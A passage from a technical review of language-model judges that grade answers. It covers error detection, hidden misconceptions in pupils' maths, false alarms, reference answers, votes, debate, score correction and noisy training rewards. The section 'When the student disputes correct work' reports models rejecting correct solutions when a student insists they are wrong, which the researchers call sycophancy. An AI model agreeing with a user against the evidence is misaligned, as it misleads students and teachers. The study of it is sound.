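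Apostolakis and colleagues call these scores an upper bound on error detection because the solutions are typed, complete and in numbered steps that follow a standard method. Each solution has one clear error, whereas real students may make several that interact, or mix errors with partly correct reasoning. The error's position is also predictable, since it was always in step 1 in the first setting and in step 2 for 49 of the 52 solutions in the second.

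The benchmark also never pairs the neutral question with correct work, so the matching accuracy on right answers is unknown. A judge that rejected everything and blamed step 1 would score 100% on reversed signs but do very badly on reversed labels. All 13 models scored above 90% in both settings, so they must have been doing more than that.

These judges were newer than those in DrawEduMath and judged much cleaner material, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

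### When the student disputes correct work

A person, unlike an answer in a test set, can argue with the judge. Apostolakis and colleagues gave the models 200 correct solutions with a message in which the student insists the work is wrong. The student says that friends, the professor and the answer key all have a different result, and asks where the mistake is.

The models confirmed between 46.5% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 98.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) of the correct solutions. A model might reject a correct solution because it can't solve the problem itself, so the researchers also looked at only the problems each model had solved on its own. The proprietary models still rejected 12.4% of correct solutions to those problems, and the three open models rejected 34.6%.

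A model's accuracy at solving the problems did not reliably predict how often it confirmed the disputed solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest solving accuracy, 95.5%, but confirmed only 78.0% of the disputed solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% of the problems and confirmed 92.5% of the disputed solutions.

Apostolakis and colleagues interpret the rejections as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They did not ask a neutral question about the same correct work, so some rejections may instead reflect a general readiness to find fault. The message also claims that the answer doesn't match the answer key, which would be evidence of a mistake if true. A judge that agrees with students will accept wrong work when the student is confident and reject correct work when the student doubts it.

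### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A pupil working out (−8) − (−5) writes that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer is −3. That answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. Imran and Bulathwela call this the correct answer trap in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (May 2026). A system that checks only the answer would confirm the pupil's misconception.

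They used 20,964 responses to 15 questions from Eedi, a maths platform for schools. Each response has a multiple-choice answer and a written explanation, which averages 16 words. Expert raters found 343 right answers with faulty reasoning, or 1.6% of all responses. Two questions, the subtraction above and finding A in A/10 = 9/15, accounted for 71% of these cases because common mistakes happen to give the right answer for those numbers. Question writers could avoid much of the problem by choosing different numbers.

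In June, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested three models on 3,702 of the responses, including 61 with a hidden misconception. BERT, a small language model trained for the study on other responses to the same questions, detected 57% of the hidden misconceptions. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, detected 84% without such training. BERT identified every wrong answer, so it missed misconceptions only when the answer was correct. An analysis of its decisions suggests that it relied on the answer and neglected the explanation in those cases.

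Gemini 3 Flash also detected 84% of the hidden misconceptions in the May paper, but only 70% in June. The June prompt added a "needs clarification" option for right answers with explanations too brief to judge, and Gemini chose it for another 18%. With only 61 cases, these rates have margins of error of about 9 to 13 points.

Imran and Bulathwela tested whether a right final answer can also make faulty reasoning harder to detect outside Eedi. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge solutions from PRM800K, all of which contained faulty reasoning. It detected the fault in 83% of 200 solutions with right final answers and 93.5% of 200 with wrong ones. The 10.5-point difference shows that it can, but the difference may not be the same size for pupils' work, because language models wrote these solutions and the problems came from competitions.

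### How many alarms are false?

Hidden misconceptions are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. Let π be the share of checked answers that hide a misconception, d the share of misconceptions that the judge detects and a the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are genuine = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × a)

Gemma 4 flags 83.6% of wrong answers (d) and 18.0% of correct ones (a). If 1.6% of answers are wrong (π), the formula predicts that only 7.0% of flagged answers are actually wrong, or about 13 false alarms for every real error. But the June paper reports 10.9%, or roughly eight false alarms for every real error.

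The difference arises because the 1.6% is a share of all 3,702 responses, including 1,420 wrong answers that can be caught with the answer key alone. Only the 2,282 right answers need checking for hidden misconceptions, and 61 of them (2.7%) have one. Among these right answers, Gemma 4 produces 51 genuine alarms and about 400 false ones, so 11.3% of its alarms are genuine. Rounding could explain the remaining difference from 10.9%.

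The May paper's figure of 4.3 false alarms per detection for Gemini 3 Flash comes from applying a 6% false-alarm rate to every other response, including the wrong answers. Counting only right answers, as the June paper does, would reduce the figure to about 2.6.

The same calculation for all three models in the June paper gives:

| Judge | Misconceptions detected (of 61) | Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 2,221) | Genuine alarms |
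|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 | about 16 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | about 198 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 | 51 | about 400 | 11% |

Gemma 4 finds 16 more misconceptions than BERT but produces about 384 more false alarms. It also sends roughly another fifth of the sound answers for clarification, which the table doesn't show. Removing the mark scheme from Gemma 4's prompt left its detection rate unchanged but raised its false-alarm rate to 25.4%.

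Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a judge working alone is not viable "at any foreseeable accuracy". That seems too strong, since more than two thirds of BERT's alarms are already genuine. However, BERT was trained on these 15 questions and might do worse on new ones. If Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 2.3% of sound answers instead of 18%, and still caught the same share of wrong answers, half of its alarms would be genuine.

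### Who bears each kind of mistake?

When a judge accepts wrong work, the pupil keeps the misconception and the teacher doesn't find out. This does the most harm to pupils who make the most mistakes. Suppose Claude 3.5 marks a 20-question test with the same error rates as in the Ghanaian study. A pupil with 18 right answers would score about 18 on average, but one with 10 would score nearly 14. A teacher relying on these scores would underestimate how much help the second pupil needs.

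False rejections cost students marks and may make them doubt a method that works. They are easier to discover than false acceptances, because students have much more reason to report a grade that is too low than one that is too high. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), automatic reading of handwritten answers would have lowered the grades of three of 61 exams, and the students caught all three when they reviewed their results. Review works less well for students who lack confidence, since they may assume the judge is right.

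False alarms waste teachers' time if they have to check each one. With Gemma 4, a teacher would read about nine flagged explanations to find one real misconception. Imran and Bulathwela therefore suggest a cautious judge for a teacher's review list. An automatic tutor can respond to an alarm by asking the pupil to explain the answer or try (−5) − (−8). The researchers consider that good practice even when the pupil has understood, so missing a misconception is the worse mistake for a tutor. They haven't yet tried the follow-up questions with pupils.

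## What raises accuracy on wrong answers, and what does it cost on right ones?

A stricter judge rejects more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Instructions, examples and voting rules can all make a judge stricter without making it better at telling the two apart. A rise in accuracy on wrong answers is therefore hard to interpret without the change in accuracy on right answers.

Judge A from the invented test set accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones, which gives it a d′ of 1.08 in the simplest signal detection model. If d′ stays the same and only the threshold moves, the same judge can produce any of these results:

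| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 42% | 66% |
| 84% | 53% | 69% |
| 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 86% | 68% |

Balanced accuracy rises by ten points between the first row and the fourth, purely because the judge is stricter. A remedy has clearly worked if accuracy rises on both right and wrong answers, or if it rises on one and holds steady on the other. When the two move in opposite directions, d′ roughly indicates whether the judge improved, but it assumes two equal bell curves, so small differences mean little.

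### Reference answers

Showing the judge a correct answer is one of the most effective ways to help it detect wrong ones. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested what judges knew about the task in three languages, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges marked too many incorrect answers as correct. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human markings of a subset. The 85% is an extreme and can include changes in either direction, so it doesn't measure a gain in accuracy on wrong answers.

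The solar-cell study by Han and colleagues does give both rates. The judges saw the answer key, retrieved passages from the literature, or only the question and answer:

| Judge | In the prompt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 69.3% | 88.9% | 1.7 |
| | With passages | 66.8% | 91.1% | 1.8 |
| | With the key | 97.7% | 99.9% | 5.1 |
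| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.3 |
| | With passages | 59.1% | 69.9% | 0.8 |
| | With the key | 83.4% | 89.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 77.6% | 42.0% | 0.6 |
| | With passages | 55.5% | 74.4% | 0.8 |
| | With the key | 92.7% | 83.0% | 2.4 |

The key raised accuracy on both right and wrong answers for every judge, so it did more than make them stricter. With the passages, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy rose from 49.2% to 70.5%, mostly because the judge became stricter and almost 80% of the answers were wrong. Its balanced accuracy rose by only five points. For Claude, the passages raised accuracy on one kind of answer by two points and lowered it on the other by two.

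Seeing how the student got the answer can also help the judge. One of the six systems that Han and colleagues tested answered by querying a database. Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results. The queries let it spot mistakes such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median. The published figures imply that its accuracy on right answers also fell, from about 84% to 76%, so some of the gain came from Claude being stricter. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8% of the wrong answers.

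*No Free Labels* found that reference answers help most on questions the judge can't answer itself. They help only if the question has a single answer. On 500 pairs from a task of this kind, Kumar and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. With the reference, the judge rejected 4.4% of right answers, which implies that it also rejected 88.2% of wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues warn that part of this result is mechanical, since a right answer simply repeats the reference. On news summaries, which have no single right answer, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was significant under only one of their two scoring methods.

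*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same division when judges chose between answers. It tested 14 "decision models", which return a choice quickly instead of reasoning at length. With a reference, 11 of them scored 90.3% to 93.4% on pairs with a checkable answer, statistically tied with Claude Opus. On questions about following precise instructions, where many responses are acceptable, one of these models scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist instead.

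A judge that relies on a reference will also rely on a faulty one. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to software tools. No answer key exists for this task, so the method derives a reference from the conversation. Using this reference improved every judge's AUROC, the probability that a right value gets a higher score than a wrong one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the gain can't come from judges becoming stricter. But when the researchers changed the value named in the reference to a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58.

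The same thing happens in marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models given a deliberately false solution gave almost no marks to some correct student answers. The false references in *Judging Against the Reference* clashed with what the judges had learned in training. The values in a tool call are specific to one conversation, so less of a judge's training contradicts them. This may be why judges followed false references so readily for tool calls.

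**When the gap reverses.** Some judges are more accurate on wrong answers than on right ones. The strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* scored 85% on right answers and 97% on wrong ones. It marked answers to real questions about Korean fire-safety law from a public petition portal, and the human raters worked from the official answer. The judge tended to fail answers that left something unspecified, as it would if it treated every detail of the official answer as compulsory. Incomplete references caused most of the strict errors in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*.

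The fire-safety judge would do better if it were more lenient. Its two rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.9, and the signal detection model predicts that a looser threshold would give about 93% accuracy on both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy would rise from 88% to 93%, but the false acceptance rate would also rise by four percentage points.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge without a reference answer can produce its own. In Zhou's experiment, a judge that had to commit to its own answer, and accepted only matching ones, passed 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. However, this method also rejects right answers that the judge can't reach itself.

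*Competence, Not Accuracy* provides a model for this. Let c be the share of questions that the judge solves and k the number of possible answers, and suppose that the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, then

right-answer accuracy = c

wrong-answer accuracy = 1 − (1 − c) / (k − 1)

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would accept 70% of right answers and reject 90% of wrong ones. With more than two options, the gap is always reversed, with higher accuracy on wrong answers than on right ones, unless the judge solves every question. Better solving is a real improvement because it raises both accuracies, but a weak solver rejects many right answers.

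It is optimistic to assume that the judge's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge fails on 30% of questions and picks the student's wrong option in 60% of those cases, its accuracy on wrong answers is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82%, rather than the 90% an even spread would give.

### Longer verdicts and sterner instructions

Laddha and colleagues gave judges reference answers and compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) with verdicts of up to 8,192. They report mainly overall accuracy. Of the 13 judges that could give both kinds of verdict, 8 did better with short ones on maths and 8 did better with long ones on general reasoning. Long verdicts raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 23 points on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 10.5 points on GSM-Plus, a maths benchmark.

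Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's long verdicts on maths went wrong mainly when the student's reasoning was partly right but the final answer was wrong. The judge followed the student's steps and accepted the result. However, length wasn't the only difference between the prompts, because the short one told judges to look only at the final answer, which also determined the labels, while the long one asked them to reason step by step. A fairer test of length would give both prompts the same instruction about what counts as correct.

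In the error analysis, 60% to 65% of errors by the three best judges were wrong answers accepted as right. Phi-4 misjudged 10.45% of answers, and about 32% of all answers were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 80% of wrong answers and accepted about 94% of right ones.

That is surprisingly poor for a judge that can see the correct answer, and faulty labels may be part of the reason. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, six judges of different sizes using long verdicts all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%. If the program misread some students' answers, all the judges would lose the same points however good they were. Laddha and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions demand, but comparing the student's option with the correct one takes hardly any, and models of different sizes would be unlikely to score so similarly if that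 were the cause.

**Reasoning modes.** Bi and colleagues compared Qwen3 models in reasoning and ordinary modes, without references. The counts here are again converted from the published percentages. On algebra, Qwen3-8B rejected 19 of 93 wrong answers in reasoning mode, up from 12 in ordinary mode, and accepted 93 right answers, down from 97. In number theory, it rejected 26 of 63 wrong answers, up from 15, and accepted 64 of 67 right ones, down from 67. But in reasoning mode, Qwen3-14B rejected four fewer wrong answers on algebra and Qwen3-4B rejected five fewer in number theory, with no compensating gain on right answers. The models also had to explain their verdicts in ordinary mode, so both modes involved some reasoning, and the comparison doesn't cover judging without any.

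**Personas.** Laddha and colleagues also told judges to be "strict" or "lenient". The lenient persona reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% with short verdicts, because the judge began to accept wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. If this accounts for the whole loss, its accuracy on wrong answers fell by about 10.2 / 0.32 = 32 points. The strict persona reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% with long verdicts, because the judge began to reject right answers. On the same assumption, its accuracy on right answers fell by about 17 points.

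Persona instructions barely affect a strong judge that has a reference. With short verdicts, Qwen3-14B stayed within 0.2 points of its normal accuracy under all six personas tested. Qwen3-4B became more accurate under both the strict persona (up 1.5 points) and the lenient one (up 2.2), so a persona's name is a poor guide to its effect. Such instructions are a crude way to move a weak judge's threshold, much like the labels on the examples in a prompt.

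### Votes and vetoes

Asking several judges and taking the majority verdict can make the gap worse. Suppose that three judges each have judge A's rates and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 96% | 25% |
| The majority decides | 99.5% | 16% |
| Any judge can reject | 88% | 58% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever each judge does most of the time, so if each judge accepts most wrong answers, the majority accepts even more. Rejecting an answer when any one judge rejects it catches more wrong answers. Because these judges are independent, this rule also separates right from wrong answers better than a stricter threshold alone could (d′ rises from 1.08 to 1.4).

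Real judges don't make independent errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times on 419 pairs of answers. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of eight pairs. Its errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax judges, the correlation was around 0.7, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

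Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, a difference of about 39 correct verdicts out of 64,824 and well within the margin of error. They conclude that the judges share most of their mistakes. If some of those apparent mistakes are due to faulty labels, no jury could correct them.

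*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries of three language models on marking against written criteria. The juries never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, though the comparison favours the single judge because the researchers picked it using the same data. When a separate decision model made an error on a set of health questions, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

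Jain and colleagues tested a veto rule with their 14 judges of programming feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. The veto, which rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. Under the same rule, 14 independent judges with judge A's rates would have rejected 48% of invalid comments and accepted 99.8% of valid ones, so shared errors lowered the panel's accuracy on both.

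Jain and colleagues set the threshold at four "invalid" verdicts because it gave the most accurate estimates of how many valid comments each student model writes, and they needed human labels to find it. A lower threshold makes the panel stricter. If a single "invalid" verdict were enough, the panel would catch 71% to 74% of invalid comments, but might accept as few as 58% of valid ones. All 14 judges missed the remaining quarter or so of invalid comments, so no rule for counting these votes can catch them without rejecting every comment.

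Over the whole set, the veto catches about 140 invalid comments and rejects about 250 valid ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own catches 242 and rejects nearly 900. Their d′ values are almost the same (1.2 for the veto, 1.1 for Gemini), so the difference is mostly that Gemini is stricter. The veto requires 14 times as many verdicts.

The veto does have one practical advantage, which is that missing verdicts affect it less. Many verdicts were missing because the judges' output was unreadable, and a missing verdict doesn't count as a veto. The majority rule's largest error in estimating a student's share of valid comments was 14.8 percentage points before the researchers repaired the data and 4.8 afterwards. The veto's error barely changed with the repair and was 2.8 points afterwards.

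### Correcting the score instead of the verdicts

Jain and colleagues' other method leaves every verdict as it is and corrects the student's score. It assumes that the share of comments a judge accepts depends on three numbers:

share accepted = g × R + (1 − g) × (1 − W)

Here g is the student's true share of valid comments, and R and W are the judge's two accuracies. With 14 students and 14 judges, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (14 values of g, 14 of R and 14 of W). A program searches for the values that best fit the observed shares.

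Different explanations can fit the data equally well, so a good fit isn't enough. If a judge accepts 95% of a student's comments, the student may be right 95% of the time and the judge perfect, or the student may be right 92% of the time and the judge may accept 97% of valid comments and 72% of invalid ones. Without human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues therefore penalise solutions that differ from the rates measured on human-labelled students, and they penalise errors in W most heavily.

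Labels for one student cut the error to about the level of the veto, and labels for five cut it to 1.2 points. Only six students had labels, so using five left one to test on. The 1.2 points is therefore an average over six tests of one student each, and keeping the error low for one student is easier than for six at once. Still, Jain and colleagues report that even in the worst of these tests, the error was lower than with the best voting rule.

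The method also assumes that a judge's R and W are the same for every student. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it conflicts with the finding that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of one student's wrong maths answers and 17% of another's. It may hold well enough among students of similar ability, as in their data, where five of the six labelled students were right between 92.8% and 95.4% of the time. The method would probably give a much stronger new student too high a score, because that student's errors are harder to catch.

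### Does debate help?

In a debate, several judges read each other's verdicts and reasons and can then change their minds. Bi and colleagues gave copies of one model different profiles, such as a "robust reasoner" who checks every step, let them criticise each other over several rounds, and took a majority vote at the end. On MATH algebra, this changed the counts as follows:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected (of 93), alone → debate | Right answers accepted (of 97), alone → debate |
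|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 → 49 | 96 → 96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 → 50 | 97 → 95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32 → 55 | 95 → 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30 → 27 | 94 → 95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34 → 41 | 94 → 92 |
| Phi-4 | 32 → 27 | 96 → 95 |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy on wrong answers rose from 34.4% to 59.1%, while it accepted two fewer right answers. In number theory, its accuracy on wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 87.3%, and it accepted as many right answers as before. Strictness alone can't explain these gains, because the judge still accepted nearly all the right answers. Phi-4 became slightly less accurate on both right and wrong answers in algebra. Results for the Gemma models were inconsistent. The 12B model improved in algebra, but its accuracy on wrong answers in number theory fell from 57.1% to 41.3%.

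In contrast, Laddha and colleagues found that debate reduced overall accuracy in all seven of their standard set-ups. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debating, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. A debate between Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%. When Qwen3-4B debates began with disagreement, incorrect arguments from the other judges swayed the correct judge in 35% to 40% of cases.

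Qwen3-4B appears in both studies, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The reference answer is a more likely explanation. In Laddha and colleagues' study, each judge could already compare the student's answer with the correct one, so the other judges had little to add except doubt. Bi and colleagues' judges had no reference answer, so one judge's correct solution could show the others an error they had missed.

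The stopping rules also differed. Laddha and colleagues ended a debate as soon as all three judges agreed, so the judges never discussed a wrong answer that all three accepted at the start. Unanimous false acceptances are the errors that lenient judges make most. Bi and colleagues describe no such early stop. They also mainly compare a debate with a single judge, so some of the gain may come from the profiles or the extra attempts rather than the discussion. Running the same debates with and without a reference, and comparing each with a plain vote, would settle most of these questions.

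Overall accuracy might also hide part of the effect. If the Qwen3-4B debate had rejected 5 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 3.5 points more of the right ones, overall accuracy would still have fallen by about 0.8 points. Laddha and colleagues don't report separate rejection rates for wrong and right answers in their debates.

Yang and colleagues found that when two judges debated, accuracy rose by up to 32 points if one was much weaker than the other. They warn that they can't tell how much of the rise came from the discussion, because their program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and they didn't keep the raw output. The best result they give for a weak judge, 89.7% for Qwen3-4B debating with GLM-5.1, is no better than the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored alone.

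### Training a judge to find errors

Training can make a judge better at telling sound answers from faulty ones on a narrow task. In the study of hidden misconceptions, BERT, a small trained model, missed more misconceptions than Gemma 4 but raised far fewer false alarms. BERT's d′ was higher (2.6 compared with 1.9), so it was better at telling sound answers from faulty ones, not just more cautious about flagging them.

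The difficulty is getting trained verifiers to work on new questions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these verifiers have improved reliability on GSM8K, but object that they are costly, overfit easily when labels are scarce and often need retraining for each new task. BERT's results don't refute that objection, because it was tested on the same questions it had trained on. The process reward models that overlooked errors on *LSR-Ben* show that training a model to score steps doesn't guarantee a strict judge either.

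## What do missed errors do to scores, answer selection and training?

A judge that misses errors gives most students too high a score, accepts wrong answers when it filters a student's attempts, and can reward a model in training for wrong answers. The effects on scores and filtering follow from the judge's accuracy on right answers (R) and wrong answers (W), if both rates are the same for every student.

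### Raw benchmark scores

Many benchmarks report the share of a student's answers that a judge accepts. For a student with true accuracy g, this share follows the same equation that Jain and colleagues used to correct scores:

expected raw score = g × R + (1 − g) × (1 − W)

Judge A from the earlier examples accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. If a student is right 60% of the time, judge A gives the student a raw score of 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87.6%. About a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. Judge B, which accepts 84% of right answers and rejects 54% of wrong ones, gives the same student 68.8%.

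| True accuracy | Raw score from judge A | Raw score from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 81.3% | 57.4% |
| 60% | 87.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 80.2% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 84.0% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the raw score is too high for students whose true accuracy is below (1 − W) / (2 − R − W) and too low for students above it. This threshold, which is the same expression as P+ in the leniency model, is 95% for judge A and 74% for judge B. Judge A therefore overrates nearly every student, and its raw scores range only from 75% to 96%.

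### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for g gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true accuracy = (raw score + W − 1) / (R + W − 1)

For judge A's score of 87.6%, this gives a corrected score of 0.126 / 0.21 = 60%. In practice, R and W are estimates from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. If the estimate of W were 30% instead of 25%, the corrected score would be 67.7%.

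The closer R + W is to 1, the more such errors matter. At exactly 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the raw score contains no information about the student and the formula divides by zero. The same denominator appears in the variance of the corrected score:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × W(1 − W)/m₀ + g² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + W − 1)²

Here p is the raw score, n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. The three terms come from the uncertainty in p, W and R. The paper's 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Before calculating it, the paper adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group, and about two of each to the test set, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. It also shifts the interval's centre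 slightly and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the margin of error for the student with 60% accuracy is about 22 points with judge A and 17 with judge B, before the small-sample adjustments. If people labeled 200 of the student's answers and the judge wasn't used, the margin would be only 7 points.

More generally, according to the paper, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate on both before the corrected score can be more precise than one computed directly from the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot replies, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

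The intervals contain the true value about as often as they should. On Chatbot Arena, they covered the true win rates of six models in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) supplements a small calibration set of human labels with a much larger set of judge verdicts that have no human labels. Its method estimates the student's failure rate and the judge's two rates together by finding the values that best explain both sets. It restricts each of the judge's rates to a range calculated from the human labels. For example, if the judge caught 10 of 40 labelled failures, the method would only consider wrong-answer accuracies between about 19% and 34%.

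These are 75% ranges, so they will sometimes exclude the true rate. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in return for less random variation. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, and a version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to 30%. These figures correspond to reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but the method still needs some labels to calculate the ranges.

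### When the correction makes things worse

The case for correcting scores is strongest when one calibration set can serve many students. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the new student is right more or less often than the students in the calibration set. Several other methods don't work in that case, including prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average error on the calibration set to the raw score. But the formula requires R and W to stay the same, and W tends to fall as students get stronger.

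Take the rates that Qwen2.5-72B had on maths problems, 68% on a weak student's wrong answers and 17% on a strong student's, and suppose that it accepts 95% of right answers from both. If the weak student is right 50% of the time and the strong one 70%, the scores come out as follows:

| | Weak student | Strong student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 points |
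| Raw score | 63.5% | 91.4% | 27.9 points |
| Corrected with the weak student's rates | 50.0% | 94.3% | 44.3 points |
| Corrected with rates from both students pooled | 28.2% | 91.8% | 63.6 points |

The raw scores here exaggerate the difference between the students because the judge misses more of the strong student's errors. An imperfect judge with the same error rates for both students would always shrink the difference. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both students gives a W of 48.9%, which is too low for one student and too high for the other. Correcting the scores with this W gives the correct average, 60%, but widens the difference further, to more than three times its true size.

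When a judge's accuracy varies with something like answer length, the conference poster for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating the rates and correcting the score separately for each group. Treating each student as a group would fix the example above. However, every new student would then need its own human labels, and once those exist it may be simpler to skip the judge.

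### Choosing among a student's answers

Developers often have a model answer a question many times and use a judge to discard the bad attempts. What matters then is how many of the accepted answers are right:

share of accepted answers that are right = g × R / [g × R + (1 − g) × (1 − W)]

For the student who is right 60% of the time, this is 0.576 / 0.876 = 66% with judge A and 0.504 / 0.688 = 73% with judge B. Judge A's figure is only six points above the student's own accuracy, while judge B's is 13 points above it.

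Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by R / (1 − W), which is 1.28 for judge A and 1.83 for judge B. Raising judge A's accuracy on right answers from 96% to 100% would increase the share of accepted answers that are right by less than one point. Raising its accuracy on wrong answers from 25% to 54% would increase that share by ten points. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, a judge that accepts 96% of this student's right answers would need to reject about 92% of the wrong ones.

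False rejections do relatively little harm here, because the student can try again. Judge B accepts 69% of the student's answers and judge A accepts 88%, so the student needs an average of 1.45 attempts to get an answer accepted by judge B and 1.14 by judge A. False rejections do more harm when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, or when right answers are rare.

Sampling more answers doesn't make up for false acceptances. If a program keeps sampling until judge A accepts an answer, that answer has a 66% chance of being right, however many attempts the program allows. On a hard question that the student gets right 10% of the time, the chance is 12% with judge A and 17% with judge B. Zhou and colleagues note that Stroebl and colleagues analysed the limits of resampling with imperfect judges in 2024.

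Judges that give scores can be more selective, because picking the top-scoring answer out of many works like applying a very strict threshold. Gupta and Joshi cite a later theoretical result that the accuracy attainable with this method depends on how the judge behaves when the threshold is so strict that it accepts almost no wrong answers. Tests with a few samples per question can't predict that accuracy, because they never make the judge that strict.

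Zhou and colleagues filtered 64 answers per question from each student model, using GPT-4o as the judge. If GPT-4o rejected all 64, they used the student's unfiltered accuracy for that question. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across all the problems in a subject, it usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong student.

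Qwen2.5-72B's two rates show how this can happen. Filtering would raise the weak student in the table above from 50% to 75%, but the strong one only from 70% to 73%. The weak student would end up slightly ahead because the judge can recognise many more of its errors.

A larger judge helped little where filtering worked badly. For strong students, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy by more than about ten points at any difficulty level, and their results were similar. Both are old models, so a current judge may do considerably better.

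### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Right answers receive an average reward of R and wrong ones 1 − W. The difference, R + W − 1, is again Youden's J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compared the two kinds of mistake at the same J. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using unit tests as the true standard and flipping the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The results after training are averages of five runs:

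| Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers refused a reward | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

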